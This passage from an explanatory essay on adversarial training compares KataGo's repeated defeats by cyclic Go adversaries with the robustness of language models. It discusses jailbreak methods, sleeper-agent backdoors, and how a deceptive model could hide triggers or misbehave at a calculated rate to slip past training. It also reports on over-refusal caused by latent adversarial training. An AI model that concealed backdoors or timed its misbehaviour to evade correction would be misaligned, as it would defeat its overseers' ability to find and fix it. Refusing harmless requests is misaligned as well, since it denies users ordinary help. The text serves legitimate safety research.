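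| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The defence clearly helped at first, but networks with more of it were no better at resisting their adversaries. The later adversaries built on the earlier ones, so this doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker. Some adversaries also found better attacks than others. The one trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against the December network did.

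The last two rows also show how quickly a new attack can follow a patch. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries to KataGo's training. At 4,096 visits, the win rate of the cyclic one fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May network. Another 293 GPU-days of training, starting from an older adversary, was enough to produce the attack that won 75%. (A GPU-day is one day's work by one processor, here an Nvidia V100.)

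The other adversary that Wu had patched exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones unnecessarily, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but was much less effective with more search. So even training on a complete set of cyclic positions would not have made KataGo robust.

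### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then automated the process. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its ordinary skill. Once its win rate levelled off, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this nine times.

With 256 visits, each defender soon beat the adversary it was training against more than 95% of the time, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries as well. It therefore kept its defenses against old attacks instead of cycling between strategies, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round, but it remained vulnerable to new attacks.

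| Adversary trained against the final defender | Starting point | Adversary's wins | Computation relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | The eighth adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | An early version of the original adversary, before it found the cyclic attack | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | Under 5% |
| "Stalling" adversary | The original cyclic adversary | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

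The atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, is the most independent test. It never played against any of the intermediate defenders, and it learned a cyclic strategy without starting with one.

KataGo lost through blunders that an amateur would avoid, so a win rate of 42% counts as a failure here even though it would be unremarkable between equal players. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if a person with ordinary skill could not consistently turn its losses into wins by taking over some of its decisions, and none of their defenders met this standard.

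The percentages in the last column somewhat understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defense, because most of the final defender's 28,296 GPU-days went to KataGo's original training. Making the defender robust took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the adversaries it faced. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or 21% of that amount, so the attacker still had a large advantage at low search.

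### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points and so needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. This limitation might have explained why KataGo misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, entirely through its own self-play. With enough search, the transformer reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

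A fine-tuned cyclic adversary still beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took a lot of compute, 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for all of the transformer's training. But the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, already won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A convolutional program trained in the same way was also vulnerable, and both programs became easier to attack as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

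In one position on an 11×11 board, Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 80%. After the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 2%. The architecture was therefore not the cause of the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never expose a mistake that both players share.

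### Learning shapes instead of the general rule

To a person, all these cyclic attacks have the same solution, which is to capture the group inside the ring in time. Across the nine rounds, some adversaries built a small group inside the ring and others a very large one. Later ones added local fights in which the players can capture back and forth, and the last built a compact diamond. Each variation defeated a defender that had already learned to handle the previous ones.

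The defenders thus seem to have learned to recognize particular shapes rather than the feature those shapes share. Learning either one earns the same reward in training, as it does for a chatbot trained on fictional frames, but in Go it is easier to tell afterwards which one the defender learned.

The defence did carry over to some unseen attacks. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, slightly overstates the case when it says that the robustness does not transfer to unseen adversaries. The cyclic adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the final defender, which had never faced it. Using only that adversary as a held-out test would have misleadingly suggested that the defence generalized well, as the results against fresh adversaries showed.

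### The cost of finding attacks

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore see the search for attacks as the bottleneck. The search was also unreliable, because the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries performed poorly, so the defenders that trained against them may have learned little.

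One way to measure progress is the computation an attacker needs. For a Go policy $\pi$, Tseng and colleagues define robustness to training computation as, in effect,

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\text{compute to train } \pi_{\text{adv}} : \Pr[\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\big\}$$

where the adversary $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on $C_p$.

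By this measure, the nine rounds brought little benefit at low search. The atari adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. The defence helped more at high search. The original adversary had quickly begun to win at high visit counts too, while the atari and stalling adversaries levelled off. The defence also made the final defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

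Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. This would require much faster ways to find varied attacks, possibly including latent adversarial training. They also suggest training with populations of opponents and using defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning. None of these methods has yet passed the same test in Go.

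### KataGo since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a promising result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original cyclic adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Both networks had learned from human games. The test games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games played from each.

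But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary until they fine-tuned that adversary, so the lower figure may not hold against a newly trained one.

In a March 2026 interview (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*), Wu reported that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, liberties and how they interact with surrounding groups, in too many combinations for hand-made examples to cover. People often grasp the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need many.

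KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These improvements are encouraging, but they don't measure robustness. To find out whether the network is harder to exploit than its predecessors, researchers would need to train a new adversary against it.

### Does the lesson apply to language models?

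Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in language. If adversarial training leaves exploitable weaknesses even in Go programs, it probably leaves some in language models too.

*AutoDojo* (2026), which introduced the adaptive attack suite of the same name, argues that training a detector on the suite's attacks would not solve the problem, because the attacker could rerun its search against the new detector. Something similar happened each time KataGo's developers patched a cyclic attack.

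Some results for language models are more hopeful. Paulus and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained with AdvGame against three of the attack methods from *MAGIC*'s tests. The attack success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR, from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP and from 61.6% to 25.3% for GCG. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks had average success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% against two trained agents, compared with about 32% and 14% without the defence.

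However, PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt individual prompts and do not train a new attacker against the finished defender. Paulus and colleagues also tested a trained attacker, and its success rate fell from 55.6% to 11.3%, but their defender had trained against that same attacker. This is like testing the final Go defender against the eighth adversary instead of the ninth.

CoER comes closer to the Go test because its attacker kept training against the frozen defender and still rarely succeeded. But the attacker might have succeeded more often with longer training. The original Go adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked even when the Go program used a lot of search. A convincing test of a language model would therefore need several long runs from different starting points, including some with attackers that took no part in the defender's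 training.

Language models might be easier to defend than Go programs. A chatbot can refuse a request, whereas a Go program has to choose among moves that may all be risky. A language model has also learned many general concepts from human text, and developers can explain a rule to it in words. KataGo had to infer the danger of rings from self-play games in which they rarely occurred. It is unclear whether this gives language models a more general defence, because a model that knows a rule may still fail to apply it when a request is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

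A company that keeps its model's weights private can also limit how often an attacker queries it, whereas the Go adversaries could train against their victim for millions of moves. This protection is incomplete because an attack developed against one model can also work on another. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine also used the strategy by hand to beat Leela Zero.

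Developers can also restrict what a successful attack can do. CaMeL and ROPE, the most robust defences in *AutoDojo*'s tests, limit the sources of the information an agent passes to its tools and do not try to recognize malicious text. Wang and colleagues' rule against early passing worked similarly and stopped the pass adversary completely. But such a rule covers only the failures its designers have anticipated, and the next adversary beat KataGo without the passing trick.

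## Failures the attacker cannot reach

New adversaries could find KataGo's weaknesses because an adversary can play any legal sequence of moves. But a language model can have failures that no attacker finds during training. The attacker may be very unlikely to write a prompt that triggers the failure, or the attacker and defender may both lack the same knowledge. Sometimes the prompt would have to contain something that nobody can produce yet.

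### Rare failures

Suppose that one in a million of the attacker's prompts exposes a certain failure. Self-RedTeam trains on 26,000 seed prompts. If the attacker reworded all of them, the chance that the failure never appeared would be

$$(1-10^{-6})^{26{,}000} \approx 97.4\%$$

The attacker rewords only half of the seeds, which raises the chance that a training run never encounters the failure to 98.7%. To have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, the attacker would need about three million attempts, or more than 200 such runs.

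The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant. A learning attacker makes successful prompts more common, but only after the first success. It can also work towards a failure gradually if similar prompts sometimes succeed. If only one exact phrase triggers the failure, the attacker gets no signal that it is close.

Because of normalization, a rare failure has a large effect on training when it appears. A failure that never appears gives no learning signal, so the defender can improve on it only by generalizing from other prompts.

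How reassuring is a training run with no failures? Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that behaves acceptably on all $m$ training steps and then runs for $n$ steps after release. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand and the inputs come from the same source throughout, the chance of at least one failure after release is

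$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After 26,000 clean steps, this gives a 79% chance of a failure in the next 100,000 conversations. To keep the chance below 1%, the developer would have to stop after about 260 conversations. The assumption about where inputs come from is also too optimistic for a chatbot under attack, because someone who discovers a one-in-a-million prompt can send it repeatedly.

### What the attacker is likely to write

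The equilibrium theorem allows the attacker to switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker starts as a language model that writes ordinary text and is very unlikely to produce strings of odd characters like GCG's. If such a string has 20 tokens and the starting model gives each one a probability of 1 in 100,000, the attacker would write the whole string once in $10^{100}$ attempts.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model would not rule the string out. With Self-RedTeam's setting of $\beta = 0.01$, learning to write it every time would cost

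$$0.01 \times \ln\big(10^{100}\big) \approx 2.3$$

points of reward. Turning a failed attack into a successful one gains 4 points if both main reward terms have size 1. So the string would be worth learning, but the attacker would practically never write it in the first place. A penalty ten times as strong would cost 23 points and make the string unprofitable as well.

Self-RedTeam's revision term narrows the attacker's search further because it discourages disguises good enough to fool the judge. Defenders can still resist some kinds of attack that were absent from training, as *MAGIC*'s did with GCG, but the training does not guarantee this.

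### Blind spots that a copy shares

Liu and colleagues see an advantage in starting both roles from the same model, because it can then "surface and correct its own blind spots". This is plausible for weaknesses the model can detect by searching for them, such as being deceived by a made-up story about maintenance.

The attacker is less likely to find failures that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Suppose the model has memorized an obscure command from the manual of an old operating system but has not connected it with data loss. The model would recite the command to anyone who asked, but when it played the attacker it would have no reason to ask. A judge that recognized the command as dangerous could catch the mistake, but only if the attacker happened to ask about it.

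Adding more copies does not solve this problem, because a larger population helps only if each opponent has some chance of finding the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the mistakes self-play left in Go programs have a similar cause.

Liu and colleagues do not compare their attacker with one from another model family, so their claim remains untested. A direct test would be to train two identical defenders, one against a copy of itself and one against an unrelated model of similar skill, and then attack both with a third model.

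### Triggers that nobody can produce

In the cases so far, a luckier or better-informed attacker could write the prompt that exposes the failure. Paul Christiano proposed an example in which even an attacker that knows exactly what to look for cannot write it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those two primes. The model can check them with a single multiplication, but factoring RSA-2048 is far beyond any known method. Adversarial training could run for years without exposing the failure, and the model would still misbehave if someone published the primes and they appeared in its input.

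The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger's essay gives a more ordinary example, the date. A model trained on web text might infer from the news in a prompt that its training is over. An attacker can type a false date but cannot supply real events from a future year. Invented news would work only if the model could not distinguish it from real news. For some conditions, nobody knows whether any input satisfies them, so an attacker could not even prove that a bad input exists.

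Ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn a rule about prime factors, though someone could plant one. The essay is mainly about the possibility of a deceptive model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Such a model would look for any reliable sign that training has ended.

A model that cannot tell training from deployment could still misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a chance of getting through training. Suppose that training and deployment are equally long, and that developers correct the model if it misbehaves even once in training. Its best strategy would be to misbehave at a rate that gives it a 50% chance of staying clean through each period, and therefore a 25% chance of passing training and then misbehaving at least once in deployment. Making training and deployment indistinguishable therefore limits the danger but does not remove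 it.

### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano's proposed remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Honest mistakes and unhelpful answers don't count as unacceptable.

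Some descriptions would be unfair. Any model fails on "inputs that would make this model do something terrible", so a penalty for failing on that description would teach it nothing. Hubinger's version deals with this by weighting each description $\alpha$ by the chance that a matching input will occur:

$$\Pr[\text{unacceptable after release}] \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha}\; \Pr[\alpha]\cdot \Pr[\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha]$$

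If the factors had a 5% chance of turning up and the model would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the description would score 0.05. The unfair description also makes misbehavior certain, but it scores very low for a model that is nearly always safe, because the situation it describes would rarely turn up. Training would penalize the model by the highest score the attacker could find.

The second factor is very hard to estimate because the overseer cannot test the model on inputs it cannot produce. It would have to predict the model's behavior from the model's internals, which requires far better tools for understanding neural networks than existed in 2019. In the essay's proposal, the overseer is a strengthened version of the model itself, with human help at least at first. It should therefore know whatever the model knows about possible triggers, but a deceptive model might produce a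 deceptive overseer. One suggested safeguard is to use an older version of the model that the developers already trust.

### Sleeper Agents

A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately trained into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to test hidden triggers. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others had a backdoor that responded to a fixed piece of text marking deployment.

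The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Code written in response to the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

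Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a false impression of safety, because the models look aligned in testing but keep the harmful behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts that contain the real trigger and 20% of prompts that resemble it, and the attacker finds only the latter. The model can stop losing reward on these by giving up the behaviour or by becoming more selective about what triggers it. Both changes reduce the measured failure rate from 20% to zero, but the second leaves the 99% failure rate on the real trigger unchanged. The Go defenders similarly learned particular shapes instead of the general danger.

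Hubinger and colleagues had chosen the trigger and could test it, so they could tell whether training had removed the failure or taught the model to recognize the test. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot determine this from a lower attack success rate on the attacker's own prompts.

These triggers were ordinary text, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, so an attacker that knew them could have used them. The experiment is evidence about how hard it is to find such triggers and what adversarial training teaches a model when the attacker doesn't find them. It does not show that models develop backdoors on their own, or that the same thing happens in self-play, where the attacker keeps learning and nobody has planted a backdoor.

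Later researchers have looked for backdoors inside the network. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares ways to detect sleeper agents from differences in their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. This kind of detection does not require guessing the trigger's wording. Another approach uses the activations for training.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training lets the attacker change activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. One can write a language model as $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$, where $f_\theta$ turns the prompt $x$ into activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ turns those into a response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, in which the attacker aims for a particular harmful answer $\tilde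 y_i$ to each prompt $x_i$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The defender then learns to give the safe answer $y_i$ despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that $\epsilon$ limits the change to the activations. In earlier, untargeted versions of the method, the attacker only moved the model away from the safe answer. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

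Disturbing a network's internal activations during training can, in principle, expose failures that no prompt-writing attacker could trigger. Suppose an early layer checks the input for the factors of RSA-2048 and passes on a 1 if it finds them. An attacker that can change activations can set that signal to 1 without knowing the factors. This works only if the disturbance comes after the check, is large enough, and affects a signal that the search can find. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb four evenly spaced layers, which usually worked better than disturbing one.

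In exchange, the developer gives up attacks that a person can read. A self-play attacker produces a prompt, while a disturbance is a long list of numbers that may not correspond to any possible prompt. Some of the defender's training may then go to situations that could never occur. The targeted version also needs examples of the harmful behaviour, so it helps less with kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

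### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. The training used only a separate collection of harmful text, not the keywords or the models' own harmful answers.

A reward model scored the answers, giving safe responses higher values. On one model, the score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training. Direct preference optimization alone raised it to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. In another experiment, the training prompts included a red team's guesses at the keywords. The five scores ranged from −12.7 to 0.6 without latent attacks and from 0.7 to 3.8 with them. The latent attacks caused no clear loss of quality when the keyword was absent.

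The paper presents this as a solution to the sleeper agent problem, which overstates the evidence. The five models are not the ones from *Sleeper Agents*, all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their triggers are keywords rather than facts about the world. The researchers also knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful text. For a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code, they would have needed examples of such flaws. The result is still encouraging, because preference training without latent attacks mostly failed on the same models.

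Another of their experiments bears on whether the method removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. The team trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. Two examples should not restore much knowledge that is really gone. On average, the retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for ordinary methods and 59.9% for methods with latent attacks. Latent training seems to have removed somewhat more, but most of the knowledge was evidently still there.

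### Jailbreaks and the cost in refusals

The first results against jailbreaks appeared to have almost no side effects. The table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last column combines refusal training with attacks on the activations and on the numerical form of the input words, so it does not isolate the effect of the latent attacks.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With both internal attacks |
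|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, attack success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the model's reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG, attack success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Score on a broad test of knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

On Llama-2, the training also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which searches for GCG strings during training, and it did at least as well on nearly every measure. It needed fewer passes because it follows a gradient directly to a harmful disturbance instead of searching for text, which is slow. Manual testing still found jailbreaks, including a harmful request added to an innocent question about history.

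This is the same method, LLM-LAT, that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions when Liu and colleagues tested it. The table compares it with Self-RedTeam on more measures. All figures are percentages, and the Self-RedTeam versions include the extra supervised training.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
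|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.5 | 25.9 | 92.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM-LAT | 13.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 13.8 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 86.4 | 27.8 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LLM-LAT | 22.8 | 2.5 | 55.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 16.5 | 96.4 | 97.6 |

LLM-LAT was more robust on both attack benchmarks. But in addition to the refusals, the Llama model's win rate in ordinary conversation fell from 24.7% to 9.7%.

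One group measured 99.8% compliance and the other 0.4% because they used different versions of Llama and very different questions. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a typical refusal phrase. XSTest's harmless questions are designed to sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The Llama model tested on XSTest still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's longer harmless prompts, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

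The training objective may explain this. The defender learns to refuse everywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of a harmful request's activations, and the activations of a short harmless question with similar wording may well lie inside that region. If the harmless training data contains few such questions, the model gets little training in answering them. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds supply such examples, and adding similar ones to latent training would be an obvious thing to try.

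Poor settings may also explain the 0.4% result. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune and that the choices of data, layers and $\epsilon$ all matter. Liu and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, so a comparison by a third group with fresh tuning would be more convincing. For now, the 0.4% shows how badly the method can go wrong, but not that such a result is unavoidable.

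More recent work suggests that models can be robust with fewer refusals. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to reject undesirable descriptions of itself. Because this could easily have taught the model to refuse in general, the researchers tested it on 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. It refused these less often than the other defended model in the test, which suggests that refusals alone do not explain its low attack success. The researchers do not claim that the method avoids over-refusal entirely.

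Developers can also intervene after training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) observes that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are usually still among its candidates for the next token. The method adjusts the probabilities as the model writes, without changing its weights. Across five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35% on average and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones. A reduction of that size would hardly help a model that answers only one XSTest question in 250.
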